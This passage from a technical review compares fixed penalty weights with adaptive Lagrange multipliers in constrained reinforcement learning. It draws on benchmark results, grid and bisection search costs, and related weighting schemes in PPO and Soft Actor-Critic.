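which changes as the policy learns. On a smooth part of the frontier, the two gradients point in the same direction, because the only way to gain return there is to accept more cost. Rescaling makes them equally long. With exact gradients, they would therefore cancel only at λ = 1. Any smaller weight would push the policy towards more cost, and any larger weight would push it towards less.

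Training uses noisy gradient estimates, and the noise adds to their measured size, so this threshold is not sharp in practice. A "fixed weight" with continually rescaled gradients already adapts somewhat, although not in response to the cost limit. Everett's theorem assumes a constant multiplier, so it does not strictly apply to such runs.

### A best weight far from the limit

On PointCircle, with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed weight produced a cost of only 4.75, leaving more than 80% of the allowance unused. The resulting agent is a poor proxy for the constrained optimum, even though it may well have been the best agent in the sweep that met the limit.

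The three-policy example also has such a gap when the limit is 25, because the best feasible policy in a sweep is M, which has a cost of 10. A finer grid of weights would not help, because no weight reliably produces a cost between 10 and 40. On other tasks the cost might change steeply but smoothly with the weight, and then a weight between two grid points would come closer to the limit.

The sweep may also cover too narrow a range. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the reported λ* is 0.07, which is below the stated range. A wider sweep would show whether Hopper has a better weight.

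Dual ascent can score higher in this situation without producing a better policy. In the same example, with a step size of 0.002, it soon alternates between M and B, with an average cost of 25 and an average return of 8.5. If a benchmark averaged results over the last part of training, as the first version did, dual ascent's return would be 1.5 higher than that of the best feasible fixed weight, even though no single policy in the run both meets the cost limit and has a higher return than M.

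When the weight reflects the real trade-off between return and constraint cost, comparing penalised scores at that weight helps to distinguish this case from poor learning. Suppose the sweep selected M at a weight of 0.3. M has a penalised score of 4, while the alternating run averages 8.5 − 0.3 × 25 = 1. The higher return of dual ascent is then no evidence that fixed-weight training failed, because M has the higher penalised score. If dual ascent had the higher penalised score as well, the fixed-weight agent would have missed a better solution to the objective it was trained on.

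### Why a higher return with a violated limit is not a win

Policies that exceed the cost limit are unacceptable, so return should be used to rank only those that meet it. An agent can usually get a higher return by partly ignoring the constraint, so a higher return at a cost above the limit is not evidence of a better training method.

In level 1 of *HASARD*'s Collateral Damage task, an agent trained with a fixed penalty on cost earned a return of 68.7 at a cost of 24.0, while an agent with PID control earned 43.3 at a cost of 5.0, close to the limit. PPO without any penalty had the highest return of the three, 78.6, but also the highest cost, 41.1, so comparing the agents by return alone would favor ignoring safety.

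On another HASARD task, Armament Burden, the fixed penalty had the opposite problem and made the agent too cautious. The agent kept its cost at 3.7, well below the limit, but its return was only 5.5. This was more than a third lower than the return of 9.0 under PID control, which had a cost of 49.8, again close to the limit.

When two methods both meet the cost limit, a lower cost does not make one better than the other. On a task in which a simulated ant has to run under a speed constraint, Yu and colleagues report a return of 3,206 and a cost of 22.5 for PPO with an ordinary adaptive multiplier, and a return of 3,200 and a cost of 19.7 for their own method, SDLA. Both methods met the limit with nearly equal returns, so they are practically tied. SDLA's extra margin may still be useful if the cost of a deployed policy is uncertain, but a designer who wants that margin can lower the limit.

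Counting only feasible results can change the ranking of methods considerably. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested several algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a limit of 25 and usually ten seeds. The table shows in how many of the 24 settings each method met the limit, and in how many it also had the highest return among the feasible methods.

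| Method | Met the limit | Highest feasible return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO with dual ascent | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 1 |

The fixed penalty subtracts cost from reward without taking the limit of 25 into account. Dual ascent met the limit almost twice as often as the fixed penalty did, but it rarely had the highest return; other algorithms usually did. In this comparison, adjusting the multiplier improved compliance with the limit more than it improved performance. The comparison does not show how well a fixed weight tuned to each task would have done.

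### Seeds, averages and the choice of a winner

Two runs with the same settings can end with very different policies. Tomilin and colleagues measured this by training every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of their tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, then narrowed slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

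These figures come from a different benchmark, but they help in judging the differences reported by Spoor and colleagues. In the first version, the best returns of dual ascent and PI control differ by 2% on Circle, 19% on Push and 25% on Button, with six seeds for each method. Repeating the experiments with new seeds could plausibly reverse any of these rankings. The best return is also the peak of a noisy curve, so it tends to overstate the return the policy would get in new episodes.

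An average cost can also hide the spread between seeds. If five of ten agents have a cost of 10 and the other five have a cost of 40, the average is 25, so the method appears to meet a limit of 25 even though half of its policies exceed it by 60%. A fixed weight close to a tie between M and B could produce this result, because chance may decide which policy each run finds. An engineer who deploys one agent needs to know how many runs met the limit, not just the average cost.

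Choosing λ* after a sweep adds a bias in favour of the fixed weight. If five weights are equally good and only noise separates their average returns, the best-looking one will appear about 1.2 standard errors better than it is. With 25 weights, the expected advantage is about 2 standard errors. In a real sweep, few weights come close to the best, so the bias is probably nearer to the smaller figure. Retraining with the chosen weight and new seeds removes it.

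The fixed weight also has an advantage over the adaptive methods because researchers pick it after seeing the results for 25 weights, while dual ascent has to find its multiplier during a single run. Even so, dual ascent often did as well as the best fixed weight or better. However, a grid rarely contains a weight whose cost falls exactly on the limit, as on PointCircle, which puts the fixed weight at a disadvantage. The relative size of these two effects probably varies from task to task.

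Settings that all methods share can matter more than the multiplier. One is PPO's clip range, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a block-pushing task, the returns of dual ascent, PID control and a penalty method rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Spoor and colleagues used a clip range of 0.2 for all agents in their first version. This treats the methods equally, but a different value might suit some methods better than others and change the ranking.

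### Earlier comparisons with a few weights

Researchers compared fixed and adaptive weights long before these sweeps, but they tested far fewer weights. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, an algorithm that calculates a new multiplier for every policy update to keep the predicted cost within the limit. CPO is adaptive, but unlike dual ascent, it does not carry the multiplier over between updates.

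"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its algorithm, CPO, with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In one task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward and accumulated very high constraint costs. With a penalty of 5, it minimised the constraint cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without a hand-chosen penalty.

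The same task shows why the right weight can change during training. Dual ascent kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose sharply, because running required a larger multiplier than the old behaviour and dual ascent needed time to raise it. A weight large enough for a running robot may be too large for one that has not yet learned to run. This could explain the failure at a penalty of 5, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

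In 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared their adaptive method, RCPO, with fixed weights on six simulated robots. The constraint required average torque below 25% to spare the robots' motors. Each table cell gives the reward, followed by the torque in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
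| Walker2d | 3,364 (24.6%) | 3,199 (28.4%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 1,768 (31.4%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 617 (28.1%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,989 (37.8%) | 2,462 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,233 (35.9%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,031 (15.2%) |

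Tessler and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method found a feasible or nearly feasible policy on every robot, and that it outperformed the feasible fixed weights on every robot except Walker2d, with the result on Hopper unclear. The Swimmer results support these conclusions most clearly, because only the fixed weight of 100 met the limit there and the adaptive agent earned six times as much reward as the agent trained with that weight.

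Results on the other robots were more mixed. The adaptive agent slightly exceeded the limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the agent without a penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as the adaptive agent. On Ant, the adaptive agent earned only 2% more than the agent with a weight of 0.1, and both stayed well below the limit.

The main weakness of the design, as HalfCheetah shows, is the wide gap between the weights tested. A weight of 0.00001 left the torque at 40.8%, and a weight of 0.1, 10,000 times as large, stopped the robot from earning any reward. The experiment tested nothing in between, where a weight might have kept the torque just below 25% with a good reward.

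Some of the results also suggest that training was incomplete. In theory, the cost of the best policy never rises when the weight increases, but on Humanoid the agent with a weight of 100 used the most torque. Its poor result reflects a failure to learn and does not show that the penalised objective has no safe solution.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar comparison outside robotics. The agent had to follow power demand while keeping inlet and outlet temperatures within limits. Learned multipliers led to the least frequent and smallest violations, while small fixed weights such as 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs.

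The later sweeps weaken the early studies' case against fixed weights. In the first version of the paper by Spoor and colleagues, 25 weights were enough to find one that met the limit on each of the four tasks, and on two tasks it performed as well as dual ascent. The early studies therefore show that a good weight is hard to guess, which the sweeps confirm, but not that every fixed weight would have failed. Their other observation, that a large penalty can prevent an agent from learning at all, agrees well with the learning curves on Button and Push.

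### A fixed penalty on violations

Fixed penalties performed better in a study that applied them only to violations. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared safe learning methods on six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving a car. They required the expected future cost to stay below 0.1 in every state the agent visits, rather than limiting the average cost per episode.

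Their own method has two stages. A policy network first learns to maximise reward minus

κ max(0, Q_c(s, a) − 0.1),

where Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted future cost after taking action a in state s. This is an exact penalty with a fixed κ, which they set to 5. Before the agent acts, a second stage adjusts the proposed action in up to 20 small steps that reduce any predicted violation.

In a speed-limit task and a driving task, the cost could fail to fall to an acceptable level when the penalty weight κ was too small. Once κ was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical across values of κ, as the theory of exact penalties predicts.

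The two Lagrangian methods in the study were much more sensitive to their settings. In the same tasks, raising the multiplier's learning rate caused oscillations and could sharply reduce performance. The problem was worst for a method that uses a second neural network to predict a separate multiplier for every state. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's, and made it 30 times smaller in their main experiments.

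The complete method combines the fixed penalty with corrected actions, but one experiment separates them. The table gives the results for an ant that must not exceed a speed limit.

| Method | Return | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,382 | 95.3% |
| Fixed penalty on violations only | 1,016 | 5.1% |
| Fixed penalty and corrected actions | 966 | 0.6% |
| One adaptive multiplier | 897 | 27.2% |
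| A multiplier for every state | 979 | 1.1% |

On this task, the fixed penalty alone was safer and earned a higher return than a single adaptive multiplier. But the method with a multiplier for every state was safer still, at a slightly lower return, so the study does not show that fixed penalties are better in general. The tests of κ used the complete method, which corrects actions. These corrections can compensate for a badly chosen κ, and may have made the choice look less important than it is.

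The result does not extend to a fixed weight on all cost. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary weights on the pole-balancing task and describe the trade-off as cumbersome to set. In another test, they gave CPO and two Lagrangian methods a limit of zero on the cost per episode, at which Slater's condition does not hold. The agents failed to improve and still incurred some cost.

More recent benchmarks only partly agree with the 2022 study. Spoor and colleagues varied a weight applied to all cost, so their sweeps do not test exact penalties. Tomilin and colleagues included P3O, the exact-penalty version of PPO by Zhang and colleagues, in a form that raises the penalty when the agent violates the limit. P3O had the highest feasible return in eight of the 24 settings, more than any other method, but it met the limit in only 17, compared with 23 for dual ascent.

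Their sweeps of training settings also contradict the impression that adaptive multipliers are fragile. For both dual ascent and PID control, the cost stayed close to the limit under most settings, and the return depended much more on PPO's general settings than on the multiplier's. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. The 2022 evaluation used TD3, which learns from stored experience, and allowed almost no cost in any state, while the newer one used PPO and allowed an average cost of 25 per episode.

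## Grid searches and the cost of finding a weight

The Safety-Gymnasium sweeps used 250 training runs per task because they were meant to map how return and cost depend on the weight. An engineer who needs only one working policy can stop at the first acceptable weight. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how precise the weight must be and how many constraints the agent must meet.

### Seven values for each weight

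Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, counted the training runs for a simulated video-game character. The character earns reward for reaching a goal, and a little for getting closer to it. It should also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each step that breaks one of these rules reduces the reward by a fixed weight.

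Roy and colleagues tried seven values of each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained an agent for 3 million steps and tested it in 1,000 episodes.

| Constraints | Training runs | Runs that met the constraints and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | More than half (weights from 0.1 to 2) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 (4%) |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

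Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal. The character met this constraint with all seven weights, and only the largest weights reduced performance. Avoiding lava interferes much more, so most pairs of weights led either to violations or to a character that rarely reached the goal.

The two successful pairs were a marker weight of 0.10 with a lava weight of 2.0, and a marker weight of 0.25 with a lava weight of 1.0. Both pairs failed when the lava weights were swapped, so whether a weight works depends on the other. An engineer who first chose a marker weight of 1, which works well on its own, would find no lava weight on the grid that works with it.

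Three suitable weights may still exist even though the third row is empty. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, and a good combination could lie between them. Each combination also had only one training run, so some failures may have been bad luck.

### Five constraints with adaptive multipliers

Roy and colleagues then gave each constraint its own adaptive multiplier and added two more constraints, a speed limit and a limit on jumping. The agent learned to reach the goal in 3 million steps while meeting any one of the five constraints, but with all five, it met the constraints and never learned to reach the goal.

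To fix this, they added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the constraints and solved the task. It learned faster when the multiplier for this constraint could also raise the weight of the ordinary reward, which guides the agent towards the goal at every step.

The experiments with adaptive multipliers used five seeds of 10 million steps each, or 50 million steps per version of the method. The 343 fixed-weight runs used more than a billion steps in total and produced no good policy. However, each adaptive agent trained more than three times as long as each fixed-weight agent, and some of the 343 might have succeeded with more training.

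The fixed-weight agents also lacked a design feature, the sixth constraint. A fixed bonus for reaching the goal would probably not have replaced it, because raising that bonus is much like lowering all the penalties together, which the grid already covered. The sixth constraint more likely helped by shifting the balance during training, first towards the goal and later back towards the other constraints.

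A count of runs leaves out design work. Roy and colleagues, for example, had to keep the multipliers from growing without limit. To test this, they imposed an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept growing until learning collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on reward and constraints to add up to 1.

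### Seven runs to reach a sparsity target

With a single constraint, an engineer can search more efficiently by bisection than with a grid. Bisection starts with one weight that is too small and one that is too large, tries a weight in between, and keeps the half of the range that should contain the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues used it to repeat an experiment from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), training a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections. They took midpoints on a logarithmic scale and stopped within one percentage point of the target.

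| Run | Weight | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A constrained method can reach the same target in one run. Each fixed-weight run took about 8.2 minutes and the whole search took about 57 minutes, while one constrained run took 8.3 minutes.

The engineer needs all seven runs only to get a network close to the 50% limit. Run 2 already met the limit with a training accuracy of 99.97%, and accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run. If the engineer only needed a network that fits on a small device, two runs would have been enough. Run 7 exceeds the limit by half a percentage point, which is visible only because the experiment states a limit, as Ramirez and colleagues argue it should.

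Bisection also requires the constrained quantity to change gradually with the weight. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a larger image-recognition network, it kept more than 80% of its connections as the weight rose by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly dropped below 40%. If this is a true jump, bisection can locate it but can't find a weight that gives 50%. If it is a steep slope, the search needs many more steps. Their constrained method consistently reached its targets on the same network. It resets the multiplier to zero whenever the constraint is satisfied, so that earlier violations don't keep pushing the network below the target.

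### Twenty weights and twenty step sizes

The second experiment by Ramirez and colleagues compares how easy the two approaches are to tune. A simple classifier has to sort 400 points into two classes of equal size, but its average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. Meeting this requirement means misclassifying some points. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values, zero and 19 between 0.0001 and 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for dual ascent. The table shows some of the results, giving the average predicted probability and then the accuracy.

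| Value | Used as a fixed weight | Used as a step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0%, accuracy 99.75% | 59.6%, accuracy 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.2%, accuracy 99.75% | 70.0%, accuracy 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2%, accuracy 99.5% | 70.0%, accuracy 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0%, accuracy 74% | 70.0%, accuracy 84.25% |
| 10 | 95.0%, accuracy 50% | 70.0%, accuracy 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes did. The other five step sizes, including zero, were too small for the multiplier to rise far enough in 10,000 iterations.

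The best fixed weight that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for dual ascent. The gap arises because that weight overshot the target by five percentage points, and a better weight could close it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The natural candidate is 1.83, where the multiplier ended in almost all the successful runs. An engineer who didn't know that value could bisect between 1 and 2.15 and would probably need only a few more runs.

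The wide range of good step sizes may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The classifier used all 400 points in every update, so it measured the constraint without sampling noise, and even a step size of 100 worked. An agent estimates its cost from a limited number of episodes. Stooke and colleagues found that high integral gains made the multiplier swing between extremes.

### The price of a single adaptive run

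In these two experiments, adjusting the multiplier added little to the time of each run. The median run time rose 5.2% for the classifier, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, and 1.6% for the sparse network, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Ramirez and colleagues timed only five runs of each kind, and the difference for the sparse network is smaller than the variation between the fixed-weight runs.

The overhead of adaptive multipliers can be larger in reinforcement learning. With fixed weights, one value network can predict the combined reward r − λc. Roy and colleagues trained a separate value network for the reward and for each constraint, so that updating a multiplier would not suddenly change what a network had to predict. Even if the extra networks doubled the time of a run, one adaptive run would still take less computing time than three fixed-weight runs.

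### Five weights for a nuclear plant

The comparison in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* shows how much a rough search can achieve. The plant is a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor, and the constraints set a minimum for one temperature and a maximum for another. The score in the table is the reward for following power demand minus the number of constraint violations, so values closer to zero are better.

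| Weight | Time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 were close to the learned multipliers. The score at 0.4 was within 3% of the score with learned multipliers, but the agent spent more than twice as much time in violation. If the plant can tolerate violations for a third of a percent of the time, five runs were enough to find a weight.

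The search tried only equal fixed weights for the two temperatures, whereas the learned multipliers could differ. A pair of unequal weights might have done better. The learning rule was also unusual because it never lowered a multiplier. This prevents oscillation, but a multiplier that rises too far cannot be corrected.

The type of policy network made a larger difference than the choice between weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. When the agent used a network with memory of earlier steps and learned multipliers, it violated the constraints 8.0% of the time and scored −450. Each setting has only one reported result, so the difference between 0.33% and 0.15% is weak evidence for adaptation.

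### Counting the runs

A grid search with m constraints, n values for each constraint's weight and s seeds per setting takes s × n^m runs. With seven values and one seed, that is 7 runs for one constraint and 343 for three. With five seeds, it is 35 and 1,715. At 3 million steps per run, as in the game experiment, 1,715 runs take about 5.1 billion steps.

For one constraint, bisection needs far fewer runs than an equally precise grid. The sparsity search started with a range from 0.001 to 1, and five midpoints narrowed the right weight to within a factor of about 1.24. A grid that fine would need 33 runs instead of seven.

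Bisection is much less practical when three constraints affect each other. Changing one weight shifts the right values of the others, so the engineer has to repeat the search for the third weight for each pair of values tried for the first two. At seven runs per search, this takes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 runs. An equally fine grid would take 33³, or 35,937 runs.

The engineer can reduce the number of runs by using the results of each one to choose the next weights. After training an agent to completion, the engineer measures all three costs, raises the weight of every violated constraint, lowers the others, and trains again. This is dual ascent with a complete training run in each round, and the number of rounds need not grow exponentially with the number of constraints. The increase from 7 to 343 runs therefore comes from searching on a grid and is avoidable even with fixed weights. An adaptive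 multiplier makes these corrections within one run.

Adaptive methods may need a search too. The table covers the case where the engineer tries five values for each setting and all constraints share the same settings.

| Search | One constraint | Three constraints | Three constraints, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of seven fixed weights | 7 | 343 | 1,715 |
| Bisection over fixed weights | 7 | 343 | 1,715 |
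| Dual ascent, five step sizes | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| PI control, five values per gain | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| PID control, five values per gain | 125 | 125 | 625 |

For one constraint, bisection takes about as many runs as a search over step sizes and far fewer than a full grid of PID gains. Adaptation then saves runs only if the engineer finds working settings after a few attempts. With three constraints it saves many more, provided that one setting suits them all. If each constraint needed its own three gains, a full grid would take 5⁹, or almost two million, runs.

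Noise makes every search require more runs. Suppose each step of a five-step bisection uses one run to decide whether the weight is too large, and each decision has a 90% chance of being correct. All five decisions are then correct only 59% of the time, and ordinary bisection never returns to a half that it has discarded. Running several seeds per weight makes such errors rarer. A grid is less sensitive to them, because a bad run at one weight does not affect which other weights the engineer tries.

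### How much tuning adaptive methods need

The game experiments suggest that learning rates for the multipliers can transfer between tasks. Roy and colleagues used a rate of 0.03 on their small map and 0.00005 on a much larger one. Per step of experience, these rates differ by a factor of about three rather than 600, because the program updated the multipliers at every step on the large map and only once every 2,000 steps on the small one. The agent on the large map met four constraints and learned the task within 50 million steps.

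Other studies found more need for tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ADRC controller, criticise dual ascent and PID control because users have to retune them for each environment. *OSIL* (2026), a paper on learning safe behaviour from recorded examples, tested five values of a fixed coefficient and five settings of an adaptive one on a simulated robot, with five seeds each. The adaptive version was also sensitive to its setting, but it consistently reached a lower cost.

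An adaptive method can depend on a sweep of fixed weights. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier changes between episodes while the agent is in use, but it cannot exceed an upper bound. To choose this bound for each environment, the researchers swept fixed multipliers on a subset of the training tasks. They used the same sweep to choose the best fixed multiplier for comparison, such as 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another, so the adaptive method required no less searching than the fixed one. The exact bound may not matter much as a ceiling, because the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of it, but the bound also served as the step size.

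Some fixed penalties need little tuning. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, an agent had to explore a grid world as evenly as possible while meeting a safety constraint. Once the penalty coefficient was large enough, raising it by several orders of magnitude hardly changed how well the agent explored, and violations kept shrinking. The method also met the constraint more often late in training than an adaptive baseline with settings chosen by search. An extensive search is needed mainly when the weight applies to all cost, because a value that is too small or too large then changes the solution.

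### Equal search budgets

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method. If researchers tune one algorithm with a long search and run another with default settings, their comparison measures tuning effort as well as algorithm quality. A fair experiment can use different settings for each algorithm, but it should give both a comparable chance to perform well.

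Tuning can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained about 200 policies for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. With published settings, the algorithm BCQ was ahead of another, IQL, across 49 datasets, but IQL was ahead after tuning. Both algorithms learn from recorded data and have no cost limit, so the result does not show which multiplier method would benefit more from tuning.

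Researchers could adapt the protocol in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026). It gives every method 30 trials, each with 20 seeds and a million steps, and stops unpromising trials early. The researchers then retrain the best setting with 100 new seeds on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. A search with only a few seeds can mislead. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated comparisons that tuned algorithms on a subset of environments, and found that choosing settings with three seeds led to the correct ranking in only about 40% of cases.

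For multipliers, a fair comparison would need:

- **Equal experience:** both methods receive the same total number of environment steps, including failed runs and any runs used to choose the search range. Each final agent also trains for the same length of time.
- **Sensible ranges:** both searches cover the values that matter. Ramirez and colleagues gave each method 20 settings, but a weight and a step size are different quantities, and nothing makes the same 20 numbers equally suitable for both.
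- **The same rule for choosing a winner:** the researchers pick the setting with the highest return among those that meet the limit, then retrain it with new seeds.
- **Results at several budgets:** they report the best policy found after one, five and 30 trials, for example.

The last requirement matters because adaptive multipliers should help most when the budget allows few trials. With enough trials, a fixed weight should do as well, unless the limit falls where the frontier is straight or curves inward, which no fixed weight reliably reaches.

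### When a sweep is worth its price

A sweep uses compute well when the engineer wants to see the whole frontier, because one sweep provides candidates for every limit. Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 runs for this purpose, which took about 57,000 processor core-hours. A sweep of 25 weights takes as much compute as one adaptive run for each of 25 limits, or five step sizes for each of five limits.

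A sweep over penalty weights is useful when nobody has chosen a limit yet. Roy and colleagues point to an earlier study in which researchers trained an agent without constraints to learn which costs were typical, then chose their limits. A sweep gives the same information in more detail. For instance, it can show that halving the permitted number of collisions would barely reduce return. A sweep is less necessary when the limit has an obvious meaning, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time.

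A sweep can also finish sooner, because all its runs can happen in parallel. With 25 machines, it takes as long as a single run. The seven-run bisection takes six times as long, even if the two starting weights are tested in parallel, because every later weight depends on the previous result.

If fixed weights cannot reach part of the frontier, sweeping the limit works better than sweeping the weight. The engineer trains one adaptive agent for each of several limits. Gallego-Posada and colleagues did the equivalent with their image-recognition network and obtained models with densities between 40% and 80%, the range that their sweep of fixed weights had skipped.

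## Comparisons on update size, policy randomness and language models

The choice between fixed and adaptive weights also arises in algorithms without a safety limit. PPO, which trained many of the agents in the benchmarks above, restricts how far a policy moves in one update. Soft Actor-Critic, another widely used algorithm, keeps the agent's actions random enough to explore. Language-model training puts weights on harmfulness, response length and distance from an earlier model.

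### How far a policy may move in one update

PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of experience, which becomes a poorer guide as the policy moves away from the one that collected it. An unrestrained update can ruin the policy. A common measure of this movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies that choose action a with probabilities p(a) and q(a), it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)).

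The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability. If the new policy turns left with probability 0.57, the divergence is about 0.01, and at 0.6 it is about 0.02.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested a penalty of β times the KL divergence, first with β fixed and then with β adjusted to reach a target divergence. The adaptive version measures the divergence after each policy update, halves β if it is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, β therefore stays the same while the divergence is between about 0.007 and 0.015. Unlike dual ascent, this rule does not take into account how far the divergence is from the target when it sets the size of the change. Schulman and colleagues found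 that the starting value of β hardly mattered, because the rule can change β a thousandfold in ten updates.

They also tested clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The tests used seven simulated robot tasks, including a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer. Each setting ran three times on each task, with a different random seed and a million steps each time. Its score is the average over these 21 runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

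| Method | Settings tried | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the update | – | −0.39 |
| Fixed weight β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Adaptive weight, by target divergence | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Clipping, by ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |

The best fixed weight, a β of 3 used on all seven tasks throughout training, scored within 0.02 of the best adaptive setting. With three seeds per task, that gap is too small to establish a difference. Adapting the weight therefore showed little benefit here, although Schulman and colleagues argued that a fixed weight is not enough because one value rarely suits different problems or even different stages of learning. Including a penalty affected the score far more than whether its weight was fixed or adaptive.

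Clipping did best, and it is also a form of adaptive penalty. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose weight varies from one sampled action to the next reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. This weight jumps at the edge of the permitted range, much as an exact penalty takes effect at the cost limit. The two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five robot tasks. The adaptive weight in the 2017 table, by contrast, is the same for every action in a batch.

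### An entropy target

Soft Actor-Critic adds a bonus for entropy so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The weight on this bonus, α, is called the temperature. A good temperature, like a good penalty weight, depends on the scale of the rewards. The best value can also change during training, because a better policy earns larger rewards.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the hand-chosen temperature with a constraint that the policy's average entropy be at least H̄. The program updates the temperature by

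α ← α − η(H(π) − H̄),

where H(π) is the current entropy and η a step size. If the actions are too predictable, α rises and randomness earns a larger bonus. This is dual ascent with a minimum in place of a maximum. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the agent can act decisively where one action is clearly best and explore more elsewhere.

On a set of simulated robot tasks, Haarnoja and colleagues compared this version with one whose temperature they had tuned separately for each task, using five seeds for each. The automatic version worked well on every task, and they concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature. They did not claim that it gives a higher return than the best fixed temperature. Avoiding tuning can save a lot of time on physical robots. A robot hand needed 20 hours to learn to turn a valve from camera images, so trying five temperatures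 one after another would have taken 100 hours.

The user still has to choose H̄, which *Reinforcement Learning* lists as a hyperparameter. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of action dimensions, which gives −6 for a simulated cheetah with six controlled joints. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A value of −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range from −1 to 1, while −2 would correspond to about 7%. The task does not determine which value is right.

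This target is easier to reuse than a temperature because it doesn't depend on the reward scale. One rule for setting the target worked for every task in the comparison, whereas the fixed temperatures needed separate tuning. But the rule is a convention that happens to work well, and a different target would give a different policy even if the program met it exactly.

### What a missed target costs

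A robot that exceeds its collision limit has failed, whatever its return. There is no comparable reason to require a KL divergence of exactly 0.01 or an entropy of exactly −6. Haarnoja and colleagues tested their agents without randomness, always taking the mean action, so the tested policy did not have to satisfy the entropy constraint used in training.

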